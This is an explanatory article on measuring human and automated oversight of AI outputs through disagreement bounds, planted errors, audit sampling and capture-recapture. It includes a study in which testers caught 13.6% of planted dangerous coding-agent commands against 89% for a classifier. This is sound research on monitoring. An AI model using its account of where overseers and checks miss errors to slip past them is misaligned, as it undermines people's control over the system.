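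With two raters and two options, we can work out by hand when an alarm like this should sound. Suppose each rater is right on at least a share *x* of each class. If the AI says yes and the overseer says no, the item is either a positive she missed or a negative the AI wrongly flagged. Her missed positives make up at most (1−*x*)π of all items and the AI's wrongly flagged negatives at most (1−*x*)(1−π), so together they can't exceed 1−*x*. The same limit applies to disagreements in the other direction.

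The AI says yes and overseer A says no on 9.2% of items, so the two can't both meet any standard above 90.8%. But A's true sensitivity is only 80%, so if an organisation required 85%, this bound wouldn't show that A falls short. The 2024 version is even weaker because it uses only each rater's total number of yes answers. These totals, 26% and 20% of items, rule out only standards above 94%.

Corrada-Emmanuel later applied the alarm to 25 items from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges compare two chatbots' answers and choose the first, the second or a tie. The two graders were GPT-4 and the combined vote of the benchmark's authors.

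| | First answer better | Second answer better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels given by the authors | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Labels given by GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| One possible answer key | 6 | 15 | 4 |

The program tries all 351 ways of dividing 25 items among the three labels. According to the paper, the alarm sounds for any standard above about 46%, but this doesn't follow from the counts. With the answer key in the last row, the authors could be right on 5 of 6, 10 of 15 and 4 of 4 items, and GPT-4 on 4 of 6, 15 of 15 and 3 of 4, so both could be right on at least two-thirds of the items with each label. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same items, reports an alarm at a standard of 50%, but its item-by-item counts fit this key too.

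The correct threshold is two-thirds. For both graders to exceed it on every label, the key could contain at most 5 items where the first answer was better, 14 where the second was better and 4 ties. That accounts for only 23 of the 25 items, so at least one grader must miss the threshold on some label. Judged by human experts' votes, the authors were right on 25% of the items where the first answer was better, and GPT-4 was right on about 14% of the ties. Both scores are well below 50%, but a threshold of 50% wouldn't have set off the alarm.

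Outside knowledge makes the alarm more sensitive. NTQR, Corrada-Emmanuel's software package for these calculations, lets the user consider only plausible answer keys. For example, if an organisation knows that at least 25% of its items are positive, an overseer who says yes on 20% can't have a sensitivity above 80%. According to its download page, the package is meant only for research and education. The package can't detect raters who all fail in the same way.

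### Contradictions that reveal shared errors

Asking about the same fact in two opposite ways can expose some of the errors that agreement hides. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) pairs each claim with its complement, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, one pair consists of the claims that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two judges both accept both claims, we know they have both accepted a false one, even if we don't know which claim is false.

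The share of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor, *CF*. It is a lower bound on the share of pairs on which both judges accept the false claim, which Gorbett and colleagues call false agreement, *FA*. The upper bound, *U*, is the share of pairs on which both judges accept at least one claim in common, so

$$CF \le FA \le U.$$

No tighter bounds are possible without labels or further assumptions. If the judges have exactly one accepted claim in common, their answers are the same whether that claim is the true one or the false one. Suppose two judges examine 100 pairs. Both judges accept both claims on 6 pairs, and they have exactly one accepted claim in common on another 79. The number of shared errors could be anything from 6 to 85.

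Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight language models in pairs. On three datasets, covering logical inference, questions about a passage and film-review sentiment, between 8% and 37% of what both models accepted was false. The consistency floor on that share, which can be computed without labels, was between 2% and 11%. These figures are medians across pairs of models, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. On simple facts, less than 3% of what both models accepted was false.

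They also used the Dawid-Skene model to estimate an upper limit on the rate of shared errors. On the film reviews, the actual rate exceeded this limit for 51 of the 78 pairs of models. The consistency floor can't fail in this way as long as each pair of claims contains exactly one true claim. If both claims are false, two judges who accept both have still made errors, but if both are true, the method counts their correct answers as errors.

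Pairing models from different families did not reliably reduce false agreement. In one comparison, it reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another, false agreement rose slightly. False agreement also depends on how accurate each judge is, and a less closely related judge may be less accurate.

The method misses mistakes that both judges make consistently. If both say that 61 is larger than 72 and deny that it is smaller, neither contradicts itself, and the method can't distinguish their answers from correct ones. When the researchers trained classifiers on the models' internal activations, using both claims of each pair, the classifiers became more consistent. On the passage questions, the floor then detected as little as 5% of the classifiers' shared errors. A low consistency floor is therefore weak evidence that two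 judges share few errors, especially if they rarely contradict themselves.

### Complementary items for human overseers

People would probably notice most contradictions between simple statements shown side by side. A better design would show an overseer the same case twice, at different times, with opposite AI recommendations. For example, a radiologist might see a scan with the recommendation "fracture" in March and the same scan with "no fracture" in May. One of the recommendations must be wrong, but nobody has to know which.

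Suppose she does this for 200 scans. She accepts both recommendations on 30 scans, overrides both on 10 and accepts exactly one on the other 160. She must have missed at least 30 of the 200 wrong recommendations, so her catch rate is at most 85%. She must also have overridden at least 10 of the 200 correct ones, so her false-override rate is at least 5%. The 160 consistent scans don't narrow these bounds, because she could have been wrong on all of them, which would make her catch rate 5%.

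These limits apply to the test, where half of the recommendations are wrong. Many of the wrong ones reverse a correct AI answer, and they may be easier to catch than the AI's own mistakes, which tend to occur on difficult cases. If so, her catch rate in normal work could be well below 85%. She may also remember the scan, so the two showings should be far apart. The organisation could instead show the two versions to different radiologists. If both accept, one of them has made a mistake, but the organisation won't know which one.

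The organisation must keep test decisions from affecting patients' care. It should also leave out cases where experts could defend either answer, because neither recommendation is clearly wrong. Some work has no natural complement. For example, a programmer who approves a command to delete a folder can't sensibly judge its opposite.

### When a range is narrow enough

A range is narrow enough to act on if, after allowing for sampling error, every value in it would lead to the same decision. A catch rate of at least 56% is enough for an organisation that requires 50%, but not for one that requires 80%. A catch rate of at most 85% is a good reason to retrain an overseer whose job requires 90%, even though the true rate might be 60%.

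Disagreement bounds, alarms and contradictions can reveal poor performance, so it makes sense to use them to trigger an investigation. On their own, they can't show that an overseer is reliable, even if no alarm goes off.

Validated floors can also support favorable conclusions, but only if they are high. If a rater's sensitivity and specificity are both at least *x*, the range of possible prevalence is (1−*x*)/*x* wide, or narrower if it is cut off at 0 or 1. That width is 25 percentage points for a floor of 80%, 11 for 90% and 5 for 95%.

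This requirement is hard to meet when AI errors are rare. Suppose an overseer rejects 3% of outputs. Unless her specificity (the share of correct outputs she accepts) is known to be above 97%, all her rejections could be mistaken, and the lower bound on the AI's error rate is zero. With a specificity floor of 99%, the AI must be wrong on at least 2% of outputs. To establish that floor with 95% confidence, she would have to review about 300 correct outputs and reject none. An upper bound on the AI's error rate requires a floor on the share of wrong outputs she rejects. Measuring that share requires outputs known to be wrong, which are scarce when the AI is good.

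## Planting known errors to measure the catch rate

An organisation with too few wrong outputs to measure a catch rate can add some. It mixes items on which it knows the AI's output is wrong into the overseer's normal queue and counts how many she overrides. If she catches *x* of *n* planted errors, her estimated catch rate is $\hat s = x/n$. This method assumes only that she treats planted errors the way she treats real ones. It doesn't require independent errors or a known prevalence.

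Wilson's formula gives an interval that works reasonably well even for small samples, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

$$\frac{\hat s+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat s(1-\hat s)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

Planting correct outputs measures the false-override rate *f* in the same way. The organisation can then use *f* and the catch rate *s* to calculate the AI's error rate from the ordinary override rate *r*, as (*r*−*f*)/(*s*−*f*). If *r* is 3%, *s* is 80% and *f* is 1%, the AI is wrong on 2.5% of items.

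### Threat images at airports

In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea of planting known targets to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who discussed it in 1964 for radar monitoring and industrial inspection. Many airports now use threat image projection (TIP), in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. When a screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system tells her at once whether the threat was artificial. If it was, she examines the bag again without the added image.

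Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted threats that 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport. The software aimed to add a threat to 2.9% of bags. The researchers wanted to know how many planted threats it takes to tell good screeners from weak ones. They measured this by reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. If a test has reliability *R*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

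$$\frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}.$$

In the first half-year, 93 threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, and a reliability of 0.9 would have taken 357. By the last half-year, these numbers had risen to 189 and 728, and no screener had seen that many. The screeners' average score had moved closer to the maximum, which left less room for differences between them. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

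They also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners caught the item in 79% of the tests. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of catching the item, so the scores help identify the better screeners. But screeners caught a larger share of the projected threats than of the real items, so a TIP score of 90% doesn't mean a screener would catch 90% of real threats.

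### Gold questions

Companies that pay crowds of online workers to label data use the same method. They mix in gold questions, which have known answers but look like any other task. *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, by Le, Edmonds and colleagues, describes a system that first trained workers on gold questions and then inserted more of them sporadically.

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) repeats a rule of thumb from earlier work that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, or 20 for 400 labels. But the rule comes from research on combining workers' estimates of things like prices, and 20 questions are too few to measure one overseer's catch rate.

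According to *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), an even mix of answers works best for this kind of test, and a very lopsided mix is the biggest threat to it. Oversight has a lopsided mix because the AI is usually right. An organisation should therefore score planted errors and planted correct outputs separately, so that an overseer can't do well just by approving everything.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that gold questions should look like the ordinary items and have answers that are certain. In their experiment with 90 annotators, such questions separated careful annotators from careless ones better than obvious attention checks did, such as an instruction to select the first option. Liu and colleagues suggest using a few tens of questions, or up to a hundred.

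Their two requirements conflict somewhat when the aim is to measure a catch rate. They chose questions on which an AI model was most confident about people's preferences, and those are probably easier than average. Such questions work well enough for detecting someone who clicks at random, but a catch rate measured on them will probably overstate how many difficult errors an attentive overseer catches.

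Liu and colleagues also show mathematically that when a bonus depends on reaching a pass mark, annotators have a reason to work just hard enough to pass. With more gold questions, they can aim closer to the mark without much risk. A minimum catch rate could likewise become the rate overseers aim for.

### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

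Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones into the regular clinical work of 14 radiologists. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session.

| | In the clinic (about 1% cancers) | In the laboratory (50% cancers) |
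|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught | 70% | 88% |
| Normal cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| *d′* (discrimination) | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| *c* (reluctance to flag) | 0.16 | −0.28 |

All six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, so those seven were visible. The last two rows show the results of applying the signal-detection formulas to the published rates. They suggest that radiologists in the clinic were more reluctant to flag a case and perhaps also worse at telling cancers from normal tissue, although the difference in flagged normal cases could be due to chance. The laboratory also differed from the clinic in that the radiologists knew they were in a study and no patient depended on the result. Still, a training-room test in which half the items are wrong is likely to overstate the catch rate in a job where errors are rare.

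Part of the explanation may be boredom. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked them whether they had been thinking about the task. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of targets being rare. But the participants did 1,420 searches online for £12, so they may have been more bored than a professional would be. Professionals' attention can fade quickly too. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, cites a study of TIP data in which screeners' performance dropped after ten minutes when the workload was high.

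### The Claude Code study

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how often people overseeing its coding agent, Claude Code, catch planted errors. The company was making "auto mode" the default for many users. In this mode, an AI classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, so the user no longer has to approve each action.

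A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%, with a 95% interval of 11.6% to 15.8%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. A dangerous command that follows 50 harmless ones is a rare target, so the decline fits the mammography results. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group or whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random, so the testers who saw the command late may have differed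 from the rest.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts but only 61% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. This shows that they don't approve everything out of habit, although some may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. The 97% excludes prompts that users had turned off. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

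If users caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did in the study, and rejected nothing else, the 3% rejection rate in production would mean that about 22% of prompts were dangerous. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. So either most rejected commands are harmless, or users are more careful on their own projects than the testers were.

One limitation of the study is that the testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Each tester also got only one planted command, so we can't tell from the results whether a few testers were very good or everyone was equally poor.

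Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it presumably built the check to block clearly dangerous commands like these. The test didn't count false alarms, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on 10,000 real actions, in which auto mode blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. The exact percentages may not apply in other settings, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss easily.

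### Estimating errors from overlap

The study also makes it possible to test whether the overlap between two reviewers reveals how many errors both missed. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that people approved, and people blocked 6 that the check allowed. The other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
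| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In a normal log, nobody would know about the 110 commands that both missed. Ecologists face the same problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. This method is called capture-recapture. With $n_1$ fish in the first batch, $n_2$ in the second and *m* in both, the estimated total is

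$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

For the dangerous commands, this gives 143 × 937/137 = 978. The estimated catch rate for people is 137/937, the share of the commands caught by the check that people also caught.

| | Estimated from the overlap | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands | 978 | 1,053 |
| People's catch rate | 14.6% | 13.6% |
| Check's catch rate | 95.8% | 89.0% |
| Commands both missed | 35 | 110 |

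Anthropic doesn't make these calculations, but they follow from its published counts. The estimate of people's catch rate is good, and the estimated total is only 7% too low. But the estimated number of errors that both missed, which is the number an organisation most needs to know, is a third of the true figure. The usual 95% interval for the total, 947 to 1,009, also doesn't include the true total.

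The estimates come this close partly because the correlation between people's errors and the check's is only about 0.09. But people caught so few commands that the correlation could not have exceeded 0.14, even if the check had blocked everything they caught. People caught 14.6% of the commands the check blocked and 5.2% of those it allowed. This difference barely affects the estimate of their catch rate because the check blocked nearly everything.

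The estimate would be much worse for two reviewers whose errors were more strongly correlated. Suppose each catches half of 1,000 errors, with an error correlation of 0.4. Both catch 350 of the errors, and both miss another 350. The formula estimates 714 errors in total, a 70% catch rate for each reviewer, and only 64 errors that both missed.

The other reason for the good result is that the study contains no false alarms, because every planted command was dangerous. This also makes two raters enough. With two raters there are normally two more unknowns than the data can determine, and ruling out false alarms removes two.

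In a real log, false alarms can ruin the estimate of the total. Suppose the 1,053 dangerous commands were among 100,000 prompts, and that people also rejected 3% of the harmless commands and the check blocked 0.4%, independently of each other. The formula would then give a total of about 28,000 dangerous commands. The estimate of people's catch rate, 11%, would be less far off, because most of what the check blocks would still be dangerous. To use the method properly, someone would have to examine the roughly 4,300 commands that either reviewer rejected and discard the false alarms, which is a lot of work but much less than examining all 100,000.

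### Planted errors that don't look real

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 TIP images from their own airport. The screeners considered 34% of the images unrealistic. In some, the threat appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed something no terrorist would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. The threats in such images are probably easier to spot than real ones, so they inflate the measured catch rate.

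Anthropic found a similar gap when it tested an earlier version of its automated check. The check missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 real dangerous actions from employees' sessions. The two sets contained different kinds of action, so realism may not explain the whole difference. The 52 real actions may also have been easier to notice than the average dangerous action, because the set included only actions that an employee had refused or someone had later flagged.

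The best errors to plant are probably real AI mistakes, including some that overseers missed at the time. Evans and colleagues did something similar when they took some of the cancers they planted from mammograms that radiologists had read as normal a year or two before anyone found the tumour. An organisation that has no such AI mistakes to plant should treat its catch rate on planted errors as a likely overestimate.

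### How the test changes the overseer

Planting errors makes errors more common, which can make people better at finding them. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters and sometimes added extra trials that contained a target and were followed by feedback. In one experiment, this raised detection of the ordinary targets from 68% to 76%. But when people were looking for two letters and all the extra trials contained the same one, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that the extra trials drew people's gaze towards shapes like the planted letters.

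An overseer who often sees planted arithmetic mistakes may get better at catching arithmetic mistakes but no better at noticing invented citations. Planted errors should therefore cover the kinds of mistake the AI makes, in roughly realistic proportions. Planting errors also does not reliably reduce the number that overseers miss. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting catch trials did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of Wolfe and colleagues' seven remedies improved detection, a burst of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

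Airports plant threats all year, so screeners always work at the higher rate, and the test measures how they perform at that rate. An organisation that plants errors for one month a year has to keep the rate low, or it will measure its overseers when they are unusually alert. If an AI errs on 0.5% of items, planting at the airport's rate of 2.9% would make errors about seven times as common. Planting at 0.5% would only double them, but an overseer who reviews 200 items a day would then need 100 working days to see 100 planted errors.

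People can also learn to recognise the planted items. Crowd workers can work together to identify gold questions, as *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) notes, and then pay extra attention to those. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the operators replaced at least 10% of the images each year, yet the researchers couldn't tell whether the rising scores came from greater skill or from familiarity with the images. None of the radiologists in the clinic, however, reported recognising an inserted mammogram, though each saw only about eight in nine months. Using a large pool of items and retiring each one after a few uses helps prevent recognition.

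Immediate feedback can cause a different problem. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who is told that a bag contains no artificial threat may wrongly assume that it contains no real one either. They therefore recommend keeping covert tests as well.

### Safety and consent

A missed planted error must not cause harm. In the Claude Code study, only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it never ran the dangerous command. Evans and colleagues gave the inserted mammograms fictitious names and identity numbers and blocked them from official reports. If a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report, they told her the case was a test. An organisation that plants errors in payments or content moderation similarly needs to keep the overseer's decisions on them from taking effect. It should also warn whoever handles escalations, so a caught error doesn't start a real investigation.

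Overseers can consent to planted errors without knowing which items contain them. The 14 radiologists agreed in writing to take part, and the hospital's ethics board approved the study. Airport screeners know that TIP monitors them. Telling overseers about the planted errors may make them more careful, but if the planting is permanent, that extra care is part of their normal work.

Consent matters more when the results affect someone's job. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum threat image projection (TIP) score to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, for decisions like this. Each screener saw about 345 planted threats per half-year, but reaching 0.9 would have taken 481 on average. With 50 threats, reliability was 0.43. An organisation that plants 50 errors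 a year for each overseer can learn a lot about the group, but it shouldn't discipline anyone based on that score alone.

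## Auditing samples of both agreements and overrides

Auditing real decisions avoids the question of whether planted errors are realistic. An expert works out the right answers for a sample of items from the log, and the organisation compares them with what the AI and the overseer decided. Many organisations already do something like this, but only when an overseer overrides the AI, in which case a senior colleague decides which of them was right.

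If an expert checks only disagreements, the organisation can measure false overrides well but can't find shared errors. When an overseer misses an AI error, she has agreed with the AI, so the expert never sees that item. If the organisation assumes that agreements are correct, it will calculate a catch rate of 100% for anyone who catches at least one error.

### Discrepant analysis

Medical researchers took the same shortcut in the 1990s when they compared new DNA-based tests for infections such as chlamydia with older methods such as growing the bacteria in culture. A specimen that was positive on the DNA test and negative in culture could well be a real infection that culture had missed. *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (1998) describes the usual solution, called discrepant analysis. Researchers ran further tests on those specimens, reclassified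 people as infected if these confirmed it, and recalculated the new test's accuracy. They assumed that the DNA test and culture were right wherever they agreed.

FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) shows what goes wrong, with an example of 220 people. The new test and the old one disagreed on nine of them. They agreed on the other 211, but both were wrong on seven of those, including six infected people whom both had missed. Resolving only the nine disagreements leaves those seven errors in place and makes the new test look much better than it is:

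| | True value | After resolving only the disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 86% (44 of 51) | 98% (45 of 46) |
| Specificity | 99.4% (168 of 169) | 100% (174 of 174) |

The revision can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse. So, as the FDA points out, the new test would appear to agree better even if a coin flip replaced the expert test.

Hadgu criticized discrepant analysis early on in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (1996). Defenders replied that the bias in specificity was small. In a later paper, *Discrepant analysis*, Hadgu used a published example to show that the method could overstate both sensitivity and specificity by clinically important amounts. He also objected in principle to using a new test's results to help determine the truth against which that test is scored. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* found that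 the bias is usually upward and that its size depends on how common the condition is, especially for sensitivity when the condition is rare. AI errors are usually rare too, so the same bias is a concern when estimating an overseer's catch rate.

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, notes that experts typically advise against the method, but it is still used. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that agreement on positive results "improved to 95.3%" after further tests on 62 discrepant results. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* used a better approach. A third test agreed with the new system on 55 of 86 discrepancies, but the researchers reported this separately and didn't reclassify any results.

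### Estimating the catch rate from both samples

The remedy is to audit a random sample of the agreements as well. Suppose the log holds $N_o$ overrides and $N_g$ agreements. An expert checks $n_o$ of the overrides and $n_g$ of the agreements, and finds that the AI was wrong on $x_o$ and $x_g$ of them. The estimated numbers of caught and missed errors, and the catch rate, are then

$$\hat C = N_o\,\frac{x_o}{n_o}, \qquad \hat M = N_g\,\frac{x_g}{n_g}, \qquad \hat s = \frac{\hat C}{\hat C+\hat M}.$$

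For example, an overseer reviews 10,000 items and overrides the AI on 300:

| | Items | Audited | AI wrong | Estimated AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 300 | 200 | 120 | 180 |
| Agreements | 9,700 | 400 | 8 | 194 |

The overseer's catch rate is 180/374, or 48%. She also overrode about 120 of the AI's 9,626 correct outputs, so her false-override rate is 1.2%. These estimates don't depend on whether her errors are related to the AI's, but they require random samples and an expert who gets the answers right.

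The catch rate is quite uncertain. The exact 95% interval for 8 errors in 400 is about 0.9% to 3.9%, which means between 84 and 378 missed errors. If she caught 180, her catch rate could be from 32% to 68%. The figure of 180 is also uncertain, but much less so, because the expert checked two-thirds of the overrides.

An audit that finds no errors can be misleading. If the expert had audited 300 agreements and found no errors, the overseer's estimated catch rate would be 100%. But when *n* sampled items contain no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 300 agreements, that is 1%, or 97 missed errors in total, so the overseer's catch rate could be as low as 65%. To show that it is at least 90%, the expert would have to check about 1,450 agreements without finding an error.

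### When some items are likelier to reach the expert

Pooling the 600 audited items without weighting them gives 128 AI errors, of which the overseer caught 120, for a catch rate of 94%. This estimate is subject to verification bias, which arises when an item's chance of reaching the expert depends on the raters' judgments of it. Here, the expert checked two in three overrides but only one in 24 agreements.

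Inverse-probability weights correct the bias. If item *i* had a chance $p_i$ of reaching the expert, it counts as $1/p_i$ items:

$$\hat s = \frac{\sum_{\text{audited errors she caught}} 1/p_i}{\sum_{\text{all audited errors}} 1/p_i}.$$

Each audited override counts as 1.5 items and each audited agreement as 24.25, which gives 180 and 194 again. This version has the advantage of working even when the chance of selection differs from item to item, as long as the log records each item's chance.

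The same problem arises before the overseer reviews anything if only flagged items reach her. Suppose an AI produces 100,000 outputs, sends her the 10,000 with the lowest confidence scores and releases the rest. Her 48% catch rate describes only the items she saw. If an expert checks 300 of the released outputs and finds three wrong, then about 900 of the 90,000 are wrong, and the whole process catches 180 of 1,274 errors, or about 14%.

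Weighting can't correct for items that had no chance of review. If the AI's confident outputs fall into this group, the organisation has to start sampling some of them. A very small chance of review is enough in principle, but it makes the estimate vary widely from sample to sample. With a 2% chance, each error found adds 50 errors to the estimated total.

Some organisations learn about missed errors only from complaints, which can bias a comparison enough to reverse it. A similar bias arises in screening trials where people whom neither test flags count as ill only if symptoms appear later. *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* gives a hypothetical example in which the two tests had true sensitivities of 34% and 43%, but the researchers would have observed 76% and 51%.

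### Dividing a fixed budget

If an organisation can afford *B* audits, how should it split them? Choi and colleagues give the standard rule, Neyman allocation, which spends more on groups that are large and whose items vary more. With $q_j$ for the share of group *j* on which the AI is wrong,

$$n_j = B\,\frac{N_j\sqrt{q_j(1-q_j)}}{\sum_k N_k\sqrt{q_k(1-q_k)}}.$$

For the 600 audits in the example, this rule gives 59 overrides and 541 agreements. The rule gives the most precise estimate of the AI's overall error rate. The split is also close to the best one for estimating the catch rate here, because the overseer caught and missed similar numbers of errors. It narrows the interval for the catch rate by only about 10%. Halving the interval would take about 1,500 audited agreements.

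Dividing the audit budget equally among groups of very different sizes makes the estimate less accurate. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 exam questions by the model's stated confidence and simulated audits of 200 answers. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.6 percentage points with equal numbers from each group, 2.5 with numbers proportional to group size, and 2.4 with Neyman allocation. A plain random sample would give about 2.8. The confidence scores didn't have to be well calibrated, because they only sorted the answers into groups.

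The rule needs error rates that nobody knows yet, so Choi and colleagues start with a pilot of ten items per group. A pilot of ten agreements will usually contain no errors, and with an estimated error rate of zero, the rule would assign no more audits to the group that contains all the missed errors. They therefore add 0.5 to the error count and 1 to the number of items, so that zero out of ten becomes 4.5%. After the second round, the analyst shouldn't pool the two samples, because the pilot's results influenced the size of the second. The unbiased method counts the pilot items as known and scales up the second sample to cover the rest of the group.

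### Adding cheap checks on the remaining items

Cheap but fallible checks can stretch the expert's time. Suppose a second AI, the checker, examines all 9,700 agreements and flags 485 of them (5%). The expert's random sample of 400 agreements turns out like this:

| | All agreements | Audited | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 485 | 20 | 6 |
| Not flagged | 9,215 | 380 | 2 |

The oldest way to use the flags is misclassification correction, which statisticians call the Rogan-Gladen estimator. It is the formula that gave the AI's error rate from planted errors, with the checker in the overseer's place. The audit shows that the checker flags 75% of wrong outputs and 3.57% of right ones, so the error rate among agreements is

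$$\frac{0.05-0.0357}{0.75-0.0357} = 2.0\%.$$

Prediction-powered inference starts from the checker's flag rate and subtracts the checker's average error on the audited items. Here that is 5% − (5% − 2%) = 2%. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the expert's figure instead, and uses the flags only to correct for an unrepresentative sample:

$$\text{error rate} = \text{audited error rate} + \lambda\,(\text{flag rate overall} - \text{flag rate in the audit}).$$

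If 6% of the audited items had flags instead of 5%, the sample would probably contain too many errors. With λ = 0.3, PPI++ would lower the estimate from 2% to 1.7%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods and derived their variances. The table applies their formulas to the checker, and the Neyman rule in the last row, assuming a very large number of unaudited items. It shows how many expert labels each method needs to match the precision of 400 plain random audits:

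| Method | Expert labels needed |
|---|---|
| Random audits, ignoring the checker | 400 |
| Misclassification correction | 1,500 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 800 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 315 |
| Neyman allocation between flagged and unflagged items | 170 |

Two of the methods are worse than ignoring the checker. The checker is wrong on 4% of agreements and the AI on only 2%, so fully trusting the checker's flags adds more noise than it removes. PPI++ avoids this by giving the flags less weight. For yes-or-no checks, the most efficient estimator that Chen and colleagues derive is the same as the stratified audit formula with flagged and unflagged items as the groups, which gives 485 × 6/20 + 9,215 × 2/380 = 194.

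The last row is optimistic, because the Neyman rule needs the error rates in advance. With only 170 labels, the expert would also expect to find less than one error among the unflagged items, too few for a trustworthy interval. It is safer to keep the 400 audits and use the allocation to make them more informative.

Reusing a checker's error rates for another AI saves new labels. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback on students' programs. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The researchers assumed that each judge's error rates were the same for every model it judged, and estimated those rates from five models with human labels. Their estimates of a model's share of valid feedback were then off by at most 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the best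 voting rule. However, only six models had the human labels needed to test this.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that the assumption that a judge's error rates carry over from one model to another can fail badly. On biology questions, one judge had a *J* (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In his case study, a comparison that reused the judge's error rates favoured the wrong model with high confidence. An organisation should therefore remeasure a checker's error rates whenever the AI under review changes.

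### A limit on the savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the AI it evaluates, no correction can cut the number of verified labels needed by more than half. The best possible method still needs a fraction 1 − ρ² of the labels that would be needed without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, and ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the AI. For the checker, ρ² is 0.21, so PPI++ saves only about a fifth of the labels.

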